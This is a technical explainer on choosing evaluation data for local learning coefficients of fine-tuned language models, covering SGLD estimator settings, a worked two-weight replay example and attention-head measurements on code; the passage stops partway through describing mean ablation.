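# Choosing the evaluation data for local learning coefficients of fine-tuned models

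## What the local learning coefficient measures and which data it depends on

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly a loss function constrains the weights of a trained neural network. The more small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, the lower the LLC. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a measure of complexity, adapting a quantity from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights make the same predictions.

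A loss is an average over data, so an LLC depends on the data as well as the model. The choice of data hardly arises for a model with a single round of training, but it does for a language model that is pretrained and then fine-tuned. In pretraining, the developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a huge collection of web text. In fine-tuning, they start from the resulting weights and train further on a much smaller dataset, such as two thousand customer-service dialogues. The loss used to define the finished model's LLC could be an average over web text (the pretraining loss), over the dialogues (the fine-tuning loss) or over a weighted mixture of both (the mixed loss). The weights are the same in all three cases, but the LLC may differ, and for some choices it may not exist. The data chosen for this loss is called the evaluation distribution, whether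 or not the model was trained on it.

### Counting nearby weights with almost the same loss

The definition uses the population loss $L(w)$, which is the expected loss of the weights $w$ on a fresh example from the evaluation distribution. (The empirical loss $L_n(w)$ is the average over the $n$ examples that one actually has.) It also needs trained weights $w^*$ that are a local minimum, meaning that no weights in some small ball around $w^*$ have a lower loss. Within that ball, let $\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weights whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. As the tolerance goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to the law

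$$\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a positive integer, the multiplicity. When $m = 1$ the logarithm drops out. Halving a small tolerance then divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$, so the LLC is also the number of extra bits of precision that one needs to halve an already small error. Three losses with a single weight, each with a minimum at zero, show the arithmetic:

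- $L = w^2$: the loss stays below $\varepsilon$ on an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so a quadratic direction contributes 1/2.
- $L = w^4$: the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so a quartic direction contributes 1/4.
- $L = 0$ for every $w$: the interval does not shrink at all, so a free direction contributes 0.

If the loss is a sum of such terms in separate weights, their contributions to the LLC add. The loss $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ with a third, free weight has an LLC of 3/4, and a model with $d$ parameters, all of them quadratic directions, has an LLC of $d/2$. When weights interact, their contributions do not simply add. Lau and colleagues give the example $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which has an LLC of 1/4 because the flatter factor alone determines the exponent.

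Scaling the loss by a positive constant does not change the exact LLC. The losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$ both have an LLC of 1/2, because the factor of 100 affects only the constant $c$. Changing the evaluation distribution therefore changes the exact LLC only if it changes the form of the loss, for example by turning a free direction into a quadratic one.

This can easily happen without any change in the weights. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that if no example in the data switches a given ReLU on, its outgoing weights always multiply zero and can take any value. For example, a unit in the customer-service model might switch on only for French. Its outgoing weights would have no effect on predictions for English dialogues, but they would affect predictions on web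 text, which contains some French, and would usually add to the LLC there.

The data can also change the coefficient more drastically. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight between 0 and 1, $f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$. If $f_1$ generates the data, the minimum is at $w=1$, the loss is quadratic there, and the coefficient is 1/2. If $f_2$ generates the data, the minimum is at $w=0$, the loss grows like $w^{16}$, and the coefficient is 1/16. In this example, though, the minimum moves with the data, whereas someone evaluating a fine-tuned model has fixed weights and can vary only the data.

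### Why the exponent counts as complexity

The case for treating this exponent as a measure of complexity rests on a theorem of Watanabe's about the free energy. Take a small neighbourhood $B$ of $w^*$, score each setting of the weights in it by how well it fits $n$ examples, multiply by a prior $\varphi$, add everything up and take the negative logarithm:

$$F_n = -\log \int_B e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n .$$

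A Bayesian posterior concentrates in regions of low free energy. A region's free energy is roughly $nL + \lambda \log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the region's loss and $\lambda$ is its LLC. The loss term grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the complexity penalty grows only with its logarithm. Suppose one region has a loss that is lower by 0.001 than another's but an LLC that is higher by 10. The region with the lower LLC has the lower free energy until $n$ reaches about 117,000, after which the better-fitting region does. In classical models with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ equals $d/2$, so each parameter adds the same amount to the penalty, but in a neural network $\lambda$ can be far smaller than $d/2$.

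This complexity is relative to the model. In the one-weight example, Lau and colleagues let $f_1$ be the identity function and $f_2$ a random lookup table. The lookup table gets the lower coefficient because it is easier to represent in that particular model. They also note that the link between a low LLC and which solutions learning favors is proved only for Bayesian learning and is a conjecture for stochastic gradient descent, which people use to train networks in practice.

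The theorem requires $w^*$ to be a local minimum of the population loss, and at least as degenerate (as free to vary) as any equally good minimum nearby. It also requires a technical condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. This condition holds automatically when some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

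### The estimate and its settings

Nobody can compute the volume for a large network directly. Lau and colleagues instead proposed an estimator that needs only a sample of nearby weights and their losses:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\,\right].$$

The last term is the empirical loss at the trained weights. The term before it is the average loss over weights $w$ drawn at random from around $w^*$, with probability proportional to

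$$\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$, multiplied by $n$, sets how strongly the draws concentrate at low loss, and the localization strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly they concentrate near $w^*$. The bracket in the estimator is the average rise in loss from $w^*$ to a draw, and the factor $n\beta$ converts it into an exponent. With negligible localization, the average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$ for the loss $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$, so multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 and 1/4 respectively.

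Lau and colleagues follow Watanabe in setting $\beta = 1/\log n$, which makes $n\beta$ about 72,000 for a million examples. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses a much smaller value. In its sampling runs on synthetic strings of brackets, it keeps $n\beta$ at 1.77 and raises $\gamma$ from 0.012 for a single attention head to 0.1 for the full model. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger $n\beta$ keeps the sampling closer to the minimum and lowers the bias, but increases the variance because the sampler moves less. If $n\beta$ is too small, the sampler may cross into a different basin, and the estimate is then no longer local.

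These choices interact with the choice of data. For a single direction with loss $aw^2$, the expected estimate works out exactly as

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta a}{2n\beta a+\gamma}.$$

The true value is 1/2 for any positive $a$. With $n\beta = 1.77$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the estimate is 0.49 when $a = 1$ but 0.13 when $a = 0.01$. With $n\beta = 72{,}000$ and $\gamma = 1$, the estimate is 0.50 even when $a = 0.01$. So a direction that matters in only one document out of a hundred contributes fully to the exact LLC but may contribute almost nothing to an estimate of it. Comparisons between two evaluation distributions should at least hold $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ fixed. The rule $\beta = 1/\log n$ does not keep $n\beta$ fixed when the datasets differ in size. It gives an $n\beta$ of about 263 for two thousand dialogues and about 72,000 for a million web pages, so the two samplers would explore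 neighbourhoods of different sizes.

The usual way to draw the weights is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at $w^*$ and repeats one update, in which $\eta$ is the step size and $L_{\text{batch}}$ the loss on a small random batch of the data:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\left[-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma\,(w^*-w)\right] + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } \eta .$$

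The gradient term moves the weights downhill on the loss, the second term pulls them back towards where they started, and the noise keeps them moving. The estimator averages the losses along the path after a discarded burn-in period. Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. A step that is too small keeps the sampler from reaching equilibrium and makes the estimate too low, while one that is too large makes the sampler unstable, so that the estimate is too high or the run diverges. If $\gamma$ is too large, the second term outweighs the loss, and the estimate no longer reflects the local geometry. Estimates can also be negative, either because $w^*$ is not near a local minimum or because the sampler has moved into a region of lower loss. Lau and colleagues removed such cases by hand in their experiments with image classifiers, and report that they were rare.

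The free energy formula applies to a ball around $w^*$, but the estimator replaces the ball with a Gaussian prior centered at $w^*$. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this replacement does not change the exponent for suitable $\gamma$.

### How well the samplers recover known values

The estimator has many settings, so it needs testing on models whose correct LLC is known. Mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients for deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. These networks compute only linear maps, but many choices of weights compute the same map, and the minima are highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues reported close agreement between the estimates and the theoretical values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland later observed that this comparison used the smallest LLC among all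 the minima, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at the randomly generated point being tested.

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stricter benchmark by generating minima whose exact LLC they could calculate. They ran five samplers on the most degenerate minima of networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and on more ordinary minima of networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, beyond which the exact calculation became too expensive. Every sampler could get the average right at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. They rated SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, as the most effective sampler. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often put pairs of networks in the right order. It failed conspicuously when the step size was too large,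 whereas plain SGLD, on a small transformer trained on text, could return plausible but inaccurate values without an obvious warning. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) also uses preconditioned SGLD, applying the same estimator to transformers.

Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima but did well at ordinary ones. Preconditioned SGLD overestimated it at ordinary minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. On the small networks, two momentum-based samplers, SGHMC and SGNHT, did best overall. Existing proofs that SGLD converges limit how fast the gradient may grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers break those limits, so the proofs do not guarantee convergence for these networks. They also warn that other networks can be more degenerate than any deep linear one.

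The benchmark gives decent grounds for trusting comparisons between carefully tuned estimates, but weaker grounds for trusting any single value. Its results also may not carry over to fine-tuned models measured on web text. Every deep linear test point was an exact minimum of the population loss for the distribution the data were sampled from, and a fine-tuned model may not be at a minimum of the loss on web text.

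### Choosing the data and the weights separately

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, turned the dependence on data into a tool. Their definition has two free choices. The first is an evaluation distribution $q'$, which need not be the training distribution $q$; write $L'$ for the population loss on it. The second is a set of weights $V$ that may vary, such as those of one attention head (a component of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text), while all the others stay frozen. Split the trained weights accordingly into a frozen part $u^*$ and a variable part $v^*$. The definition then requires a neighbourhood $B$ of $v^*$ in which

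$$L'(u^*,v) \ge L'(u^*,v^*) \quad \text{for all } v \in B .$$

In other words, the trained weights must minimize the chosen loss along the chosen directions. Given that, let $\mathrm{vol}(t)$ be the volume of those $v$ in $B$ whose loss $L'(u^*,v)$ lies within $t$ of $L'(u^*,v^*)$. Wang and colleagues obtain the weight- and data-refined LLC by comparing this volume with the volume at half the tolerance, as the tolerance goes to zero:

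$$\lim_{t\to 0^+}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{vol}(t)}{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)} = \lambda(w^*;V,q') .$$

This is the same exponent as before, expressed as bits per halving of the error. It is called the data-refined LLC when $V$ contains all the weights and only the data changes, and the weight-refined LLC when the data is the training data and only some weights may vary. The modified estimator restricts SGLD steps to $V$ and computes both the gradients and the average loss from samples of $q'$. Wang and colleagues used these quantities to track how attention heads specialize in a two-layer transformer that was pretrained but not fine-tuned.

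*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a similar justification for measuring a trained model off its training distribution: the estimator approximates a true LLC near any local minimum of the loss being used, however the weights were obtained. This is correct, but the justification then depends entirely on whether the weights are a local minimum of the new loss.

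There is good reason to doubt that fine-tuned weights $v^*$ are a local minimum of the loss on web text. At the end of pretraining, the gradient of the pretraining loss is ideally close to zero. Fine-tuning then moves the weights towards a minimum of the fine-tuning loss, without constraining the pretraining gradient to stay near zero. If that gradient has a nonzero component along the directions in $V$, a small enough step against it lowers the pretraining loss. Every neighbourhood of $v^*$ then contains weights with lower loss, so there is no LLC on web text to estimate, although the sampler will still return a number.

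A shared minimum, meaning weights that locally minimize both the pretraining and fine-tuning losses, avoids the problem for either dataset, any mixture of them and any choice of $V$. Freezing most of the weights can also help, since the condition then covers fewer directions, but one would have to check it for the particular component. The fine-tuning loss is the safer candidate, but it is not certain to meet the condition because developers often stop fine-tuning before it converges.

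Published estimates are already sometimes computed at weights that may not be a local minimum of the loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to tell whether weights are a local minimum, and that they usually take estimates during training, when the weights are unlikely to be one. Lau and colleagues trained some image classifiers with a penalty on large weights, then sampled using the loss without the penalty, for which the trained weights are in general not quite a minimum. Only experiments can show how far from a minimum the weights can be before the estimates become unreliable, and the difference between web text and a narrow fine-tuning set may have a much larger effect than a weight penalty. A quick first test is to measure the gradient of the chosen loss at the trained weights on a large fresh sample. A gradient clearly different from zero rules out a local minimum,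 but a small one could also occur at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some direction.

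## A two-parameter model fine-tuned with and without replay

A model with two weights is small enough to work out every LLC by hand and show what the estimator returns when the weights do not minimize the chosen loss. The model below is a constructed example, not a published experiment, and the calculations are original unless a source is cited.

The model takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $ax_1+bx_2$, where $a$ and $b$ are its weights. Its loss is the squared error. Every pretraining example has the input (1, 1) and the correct output 1, while every fine-tuning example has the input (1, 0) and the correct output 2. The two losses are therefore

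$$L_{\text{pre}} = (a+b-1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{ft}} = (a-2)^2 .$$

The pretraining data constrain only the sum of the weights, so any pair that adds up to 1 fits them perfectly. Suppose pretraining ends at (0.5, 0.5).

### Two endpoints

Fine-tuning on the new data alone changes only $a$. The fine-tuning loss does not contain $b$, so gradient descent leaves $b$ at 0.5 while $a$ rises to 2. At the endpoint (2, 0.5) the fine-tuning loss is zero, but the model now outputs 2.5 on the pretraining input instead of 1, and the pretraining loss is 2.25. (How far real fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss is an empirical matter.)

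The gradient of the pretraining loss at (2, 0.5) is (3, 3), so slightly decreasing either weight lowers that loss. The endpoint is therefore not a local minimum of the pretraining loss and has no LLC on pretraining data. Freezing one weight does not fix this, because the loss still slopes along the other. The fine-tuning gradient is zero at this point, so mixing in fine-tuning data cannot cancel the pretraining gradient, and only the pure fine-tuning loss has an LLC there.

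With replay, the developers mix pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data. Gradient descent then minimizes

$$L_p = (1-p)\,L_{\text{pre}} + p\,L_{\text{ft}},$$

where $p$ is the share of fine-tuning data, strictly between 0 and 1. At the start only $a$ moves, because the pretraining loss is still at its minimum. Once $a$ has risen, the sum of the weights exceeds 1 and the pretraining examples push both weights down. The fine-tuning examples hold $a$ up, so in the end $b$ does the adjusting. Training finishes at (2, −1), where both losses are zero. This is the only shared minimum, and replay reaches it for any $p$ between 0 and 1.

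### Exact LLCs at the shared minimum

We find the LLCs at (2, −1) by measuring the area, within a small disc of radius $r$ around that point, where each loss stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The pretraining loss stays below $\varepsilon$ where $a+b$ is within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of 1, which is a diagonal strip of width $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ and length about $2r$. Its area shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC on pretraining data is 1/2, even though both weights affect the loss. The fine-tuning loss stays below $\varepsilon$ where $a$ is within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of 2, which is a vertical strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the LLC on fine-tuning data is also 1/2.

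The mixed loss stays below $\varepsilon$ only in a small ellipse around the point where the strips cross. The area of the ellipse is

$$\frac{\pi\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

so the LLC is 1 for every mixture. With equal proportions the area is $6.3\,\varepsilon$, and with 1% fine-tuning data it is $31.6\,\varepsilon$. The proportions change the constant in front by a factor of five but leave the exponent alone.

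The LLC on pretraining data is 1/2 both at the starting point (0.5, 0.5) and after fine-tuning with replay, although both weights have moved and the model has learned a new task. We can't compare the LLC before and after fine-tuning on the fine-tuning data or on a mixture, because the starting point is not a minimum of either loss. In this model, no single choice of data gives a change in the LLC that we could attribute to fine-tuning.

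### Weights that moved and weights that the data constrain

One might hope to isolate the effect of fine-tuning by restricting the weights as well as the data. Using the definition of Wang and colleagues, one can freeze one weight at its final value and compute the exact LLC for the other:

| Weights allowed to vary at (2, −1) | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
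| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only $a$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only $b$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

When only $b$ varies, the pretraining loss is $(b+1)^2$, which is quadratic around $b=-1$, and the fine-tuning loss is zero for every $b$. The LLC of $b$ on fine-tuning data is therefore 0. Yet $b$ moved from 0.5 to −1 during fine-tuning, the same distance as $a$, even though the fine-tuning data don't constrain it. This happened because moving $a$ had changed the model's answer on pretraining data, and replay adjusted $b$ to restore that answer.

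A weight can also have a positive LLC on the fine-tuning data without having changed during fine-tuning. If the correct output on those data had been 0.5 instead of 2, neither weight would have moved, but the LLC of $a$ on them would still be 1/2. The weight- and data-refined LLC shows which weights the chosen data constrain now. Finding out which weights fine-tuning changed requires comparing them with the base model's weights.

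In the pretraining column, each weight has an LLC of 1/2 on its own, and the two weights together also have an LLC of 1/2, because an increase in one can cancel a decrease in the other. The LLCs of separate components, such as attention heads, therefore need not add up to the LLC of the whole model.

### Why the proportions of a mixture do not change the exact LLC

The ellipse gave the same exponent for every $p$, and this holds for any model at a shared minimum. Let $K_1$ be the amount by which the pretraining loss exceeds its value at the shared minimum, and $K_2$ the same amount for the fine-tuning loss. In a small enough ball, neither is negative. The mixed loss exceeds its own minimum by $K_p = (1-p)K_1 + pK_2$. If $m$ is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, then

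$$m\,(K_1+K_2) \;\le\; K_p \;\le\; K_1+K_2 .$$

Write $V_p(\varepsilon)$ for the volume in which $K_p$ is below $\varepsilon$, and $V(\varepsilon)$ for the volume in which $K_1+K_2$ is below $\varepsilon$. A larger function stays below the tolerance in a smaller region, so the inequalities turn into

$$V(\varepsilon) \;\le\; V_p(\varepsilon) \;\le\; V(\varepsilon/m).$$

For small tolerances, $V(\varepsilon)$ follows the volume law with some exponent $\lambda$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon/m$ multiplies the volume by a factor that tends to $m^{-\lambda}$, which does not depend on $\varepsilon$. Both bounds therefore shrink with exponent $\lambda$, and so does $V_p$, which lies between them. Since $V$ does not depend on $p$, every mixture with positive proportions has the same LLC.

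The mixture's LLC is also at least as large as that of either part. Because $K_p \ge (1-p)K_1$, every point that keeps the mixed loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum keeps the pretraining loss within $\varepsilon/(1-p)$ of its own. If $V_1$ is the volume for the pretraining loss, then

$$V_p(\varepsilon) \;\le\; V_1\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-p}\right).$$

The volume for the mixture is at most a constant multiple of the volume for pretraining data, so it shrinks at least as fast and its exponent is at least as large. The same argument with $K_2$ and $p$ applies to the fine-tuning data. The argument still holds if some weights are frozen, provided that the remaining weights minimize both losses.

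The comparison rules behind this proof are standard. They appear in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) and in *Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity* (2019), which credits them to Watanabe's book. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026), Muta and Imaizumi prove both rules for analytic functions, which equal their power series near each point. They note that ReLU networks are not analytic. The volume argument above still works whenever the volumes follow the usual law.

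In the two-weight model, the mixture's LLC is the sum of the parts' LLCs because the two datasets constrain independent combinations of the weights. This does not hold in general. If both datasets constrained the same combination, the mixture's LLC would be 1/2. Intermediate values are also possible. For example, the losses $y^2$ and $(y-x^2)^2$ each have an LLC of 1/2 at the origin, but a mixture of them behaves like $y^2+x^4$ and has an LLC of 3/4.

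Muta and Imaizumi also prove that the LLC at any local minimum of an analytic loss is at least half the rank of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). The rank counts the directions in which the loss curves upwards to second order. At (2, −1) the rank is 1 for each dataset and 2 for a mixture, so the bound equals the LLCs found above. For $y^2+x^4$ the rank is 1 because the second derivative in the quartic direction is zero at the minimum. The bound is therefore 1/2, below the true LLC of 3/4.

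All of this depends on the two losses sharing a minimum. When the datasets conflict, training with replay usually ends at a point that minimizes neither loss. Suppose a model has one weight, with a pretraining loss of $w^2$ and a fine-tuning loss of $(w-1)^2$. Training on 30% pretraining data and 70% fine-tuning data ends at $w=0.7$, where the weighted gradients cancel. At that point, the LLC is 1/2 on the 30/70 mixture, but it does not exist on either dataset alone or on a mixture with any other proportions. The training mixture is therefore the natural choice for evaluating a real model trained with replay. Evaluating on different proportions requires some evidence that the weights are close to a minimum of both losses.

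### Why the estimate does depend on the proportions

The exact LLC takes the tolerance all the way to zero, whereas a sampler explores a neighbourhood of finite size. The earlier formula for the estimate along a single quadratic direction shows what difference this makes. If the loss rises as $\mu x^2/2$, where $\mu$ is the curvature, and $\tau$ stands for the estimator's $n\beta$, the formula becomes

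$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = \frac{\tau\mu}{\gamma} = \tau r^2\mu .$$

Here $r = 1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ is the sampling radius, the standard deviation the draws would have if the loss were flat. So $s$ is the inverse temperature times the squared radius times the curvature. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* gives the formula in this form and sums it over all directions, using the eigenvalues of the Fisher information as the curvatures. A direction contributes nearly the full 1/2 when $s$ is large and almost nothing when $s$ is small.

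With $s=100$ the contribution is 0.495. Suppose only the fine-tuning data constrain this direction and they make up 1% of a mixture. The curvature of the mixed loss is then a hundred times smaller, so $s$ falls to 1 and the contribution drops to 0.25, although the direction's contribution to the exact LLC is still 1/2.

The two-weight model shows the same effect at (2, −1). The table compares its exact LLC with the estimate from a perfect sampler at $\gamma=1$, first with $n\beta=50$ and then with $n\beta=5{,}000$:

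| Share of fine-tuning data | Exact LLC | Estimate, $n\beta=50$ | Estimate, $n\beta=5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.664 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.912 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.744 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.500 |

The exact LLC jumps from 1/2 to 1 as soon as the mixture contains any fine-tuning data, but the estimate rises gradually as that share grows. At a share of 1% and $n\beta=50$, the fine-tuning data add 0.17 to the estimate, less than the 0.25 above. The increase is smaller because pretraining leaves the parameters free to move along the diagonal where $a$ rises as $b$ falls. A step along this diagonal changes $a$ by only 71% of the step's length, which halves the curvature.

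Simply pooling the available data causes this problem. Two thousand dialogues added to a million web pages make up 0.2% of the examples. A direction that would have $s=100$ on the dialogues alone then has $s=0.2$ and contributes 0.08 to the estimate. The pooled estimate would be almost the same as the estimate on web text, so one could wrongly conclude that the dialogues constrain nothing new. It is better to set the proportions deliberately, report them, and repeat the estimate at a higher $n\beta$ to see whether directions are still missing.

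Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, reach a similar conclusion for models of text, though they don't consider fine-tuning. They break a distribution of token sequences down into patterns of decreasing strength and prove, under technical assumptions, that LLC estimates barely differ between the full distribution and a simplified one that omits the weakest patterns. Raising the inverse temperature lowers the cutoff for omitted patterns, so rarer pairs of tokens begin to affect the estimates.

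Chen and Murfet report settings of $n\beta=10$ and $\gamma=300$ for Pythia-6.9B, a pretrained language model with 6.9 billion parameters. With these values, a direction needs a curvature of 30 to contribute 0.25. A direction constrained by only 1% of the data needs a curvature of 3,000 on those data to contribute as much. Their theorem also requires the curvature to stay below 30 in every direction, so for a quadratic loss it applies only when every direction contributes less than 0.25. It is unclear whether language models meet this condition. Chen and Murfet cite a largest curvature of about 150 for a small image classifier, and they found no measurements for large transformers.

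### Estimates away from a minimum

So far the weights have been at a minimum of the evaluation loss. Now let the minimum be at $x=0$ and the trained weight at a distance $d$ from it. The localization pulls the draws towards $d$ while the loss pulls them towards 0. Writing $k=\tau\mu$ for the inverse temperature times the curvature, the draws follow a Gaussian with mean $\gamma d/(k+\gamma)$ and variance $1/(k+\gamma)$. The average loss of the draws, multiplied by $\tau$, is

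$$\frac{k}{2}\left[\frac{1}{k+\gamma} + \frac{\gamma^2d^2}{(k+\gamma)^2}\right].$$

The estimator subtracts the loss at the trained weight, which after the same multiplication is $kd^2/2$. The result is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{k+\gamma} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\,k\,d^2\left[1-\frac{\gamma^2}{(k+\gamma)^2}\right].$$

The first term is the estimate at a true minimum. The second is a penalty for starting from a point where the loss is higher than necessary. For $k=100$ and $\gamma=1$ the formula gives the following values, shown with the share of draws that have a lower loss than the trained weight:

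| Displacement $d$ | Estimate | Draws with lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.495 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.370 | 38% |
| 0.07 | 0.250 | 52% |
| 0.1 | −0.005 | 69% |
| 0.2 | −1.505 | 96% |

A negative value cannot be a complexity. The region within a small tolerance lies inside the region within a larger one, so its volume cannot grow as the tolerance shrinks, and the exponent cannot be negative. What the estimator has measured is mostly how much lower the loss could be nearby. With weak localization,

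$$\hat\lambda \;\approx\; \lambda - n\beta\left[L(w^*)-L_{\min}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC at the nearby minimum and $L_{\min}$ is the loss there. The second term grows in proportion to $n\beta$, so the estimate does not settle on any value. Doubling $n\beta$ takes the estimate at $d=0.2$ from −1.5 to −3.5, whereas at a true minimum it barely changes, from 0.495 to 0.498.

The model fine-tuned without replay, at (2, 0.5), is an extreme case. With $n\beta=50$ and $\gamma=1$, its estimate on pretraining data is −112, which is 1/2 minus 50 times the pretraining loss of 2.25. The estimate is about −55 on an equal mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data, and 0.495 on fine-tuning data alone, where the point is a minimum of the loss.

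Computing the volumes at (2, 0.5) even though it is not a local minimum does not give a usable number either. Two definitions that agree at a minimum give different exponents there. Lau and colleagues count the weights whose loss is below $L(w^*)$ plus the tolerance. This includes roughly half of any small disc around the point, however small the tolerance, so the exponent would be 0. Wang and colleagues use the absolute difference in loss, which leaves only a thin strip around the line of equal loss, so the exponent would be 1.

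Positive estimates can be just as misleading. At $d=0.07$ the estimate is 0.25, the same as for a quartic direction at a true minimum or a quadratic direction that only 1% of the data constrain. Raising $n\beta$ tenfold separates the three cases. The estimate stays near 0.25 for the quartic direction, rises to 0.45 for the rarely constrained one, and falls to −1.95 for the displaced one.

Stronger localization (a larger $\gamma$) hides the problem without solving it, though Lau and colleagues mention it as a possible remedy for negative estimates. At $d=0.2$, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 300 changes the estimate from −1.5 to −0.75, and raising it to 10,000 gives −0.03. The estimate approaches zero because the draws hardly leave the starting point. At a true minimum it would also shrink, to 0.125 at $\gamma=300$ and 0.005 at $\gamma=10{,}000$.

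*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports related negative values among its LLC estimates for a small network at points where the gradient is zero. The estimates were close to the theoretical values at points with low loss. At points with higher loss, a badly chosen step size could let the sampler escape to a lower-loss state, producing negative values. To prevent this from distorting the estimates, the paper tuned the step size for each group of points, ran ten independent chains at each point, and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the draws had a lower loss than the point itself.

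That filter catches more bad runs than checking the sign of the estimate does. In the one-dimensional example, it would reject the run at $d=0.05$, where the estimate is a plausible 0.37 but 38% of the draws have a lower loss. However, it can't correct the estimate. Discarding chains makes sense when the sampler has moved away from a real minimum, but a correctly working sampler also finds lower losses when it starts on a slope.

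In a large model even this filter can fail. Suppose 1,000 directions with $k=100$ and $\gamma=1$ are at their minimum and another such direction is displaced by 0.2. The 1,000 directions contribute about 495 to the estimate, and the displaced one subtracts 1.5. The rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$, has a standard deviation of only about 22 across draws, so practically no draw has a lower loss than the trained weights. The total looks normal, and it would still be positive if the displacement were ten times as large, which would lower it by about 200.

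Trained language models are probably not at a minimum of their population loss, yet estimates often look sensible. Chen and Murfet suggest that the sampler may in effect respond to a simplified loss that covers only the patterns the model has learned, and that the weights may be at a minimum of that loss. This explanation is plausible for pretrained models evaluated on pretraining data, but it gives little support to evaluating a fine-tuned model on data it has partly forgotten. It holds only if the patterns left out of the simplified loss have little effect on the gradient, and at (2, 0.5) the forgotten pattern makes up all of the pretraining data and its gradient is large. Measuring the loss against the model's own predictions avoids this problem, because the trained weights always minimize that loss, but the loss then no longer depends on whether the predictions are right.

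## Attention heads measured on code and on mixed text

Wang and colleagues published their refined LLCs in October 2024, along with an experiment in which they changed the evaluation data for a small language model and kept its trained weights fixed. The model was only pretrained, so the experiment can't show what fine-tuning does to an LLC, but it does show how much the estimate for a single component depends on the evaluation text.

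The model is a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. It has about 3 million parameters, a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and a context length of 1,024 tokens. Wang and colleagues trained it for about 50,000 steps on a filtered subset of the Pile, a public collection of text and code from many sources.

At checkpoints throughout training, they estimated a separate LLC for each head by projecting the SGLD steps onto its weights. They computed the losses on either the pretraining data or another dataset, such as GitHub code. They used $n\beta=30$, $\gamma=200$ and four chains of 200 draws with no burn-in. Watanabe's rule $\beta=1/\log n$ would give $n\beta=30$ only for a dataset of about 150 examples. Chen and Murfet explain that researchers depart from the rule because SGLD behaves better at other inverse temperatures.

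### What the sixteen heads do

To find out what each head does, Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output with the output's average over the data (mean ablation). They then searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most.

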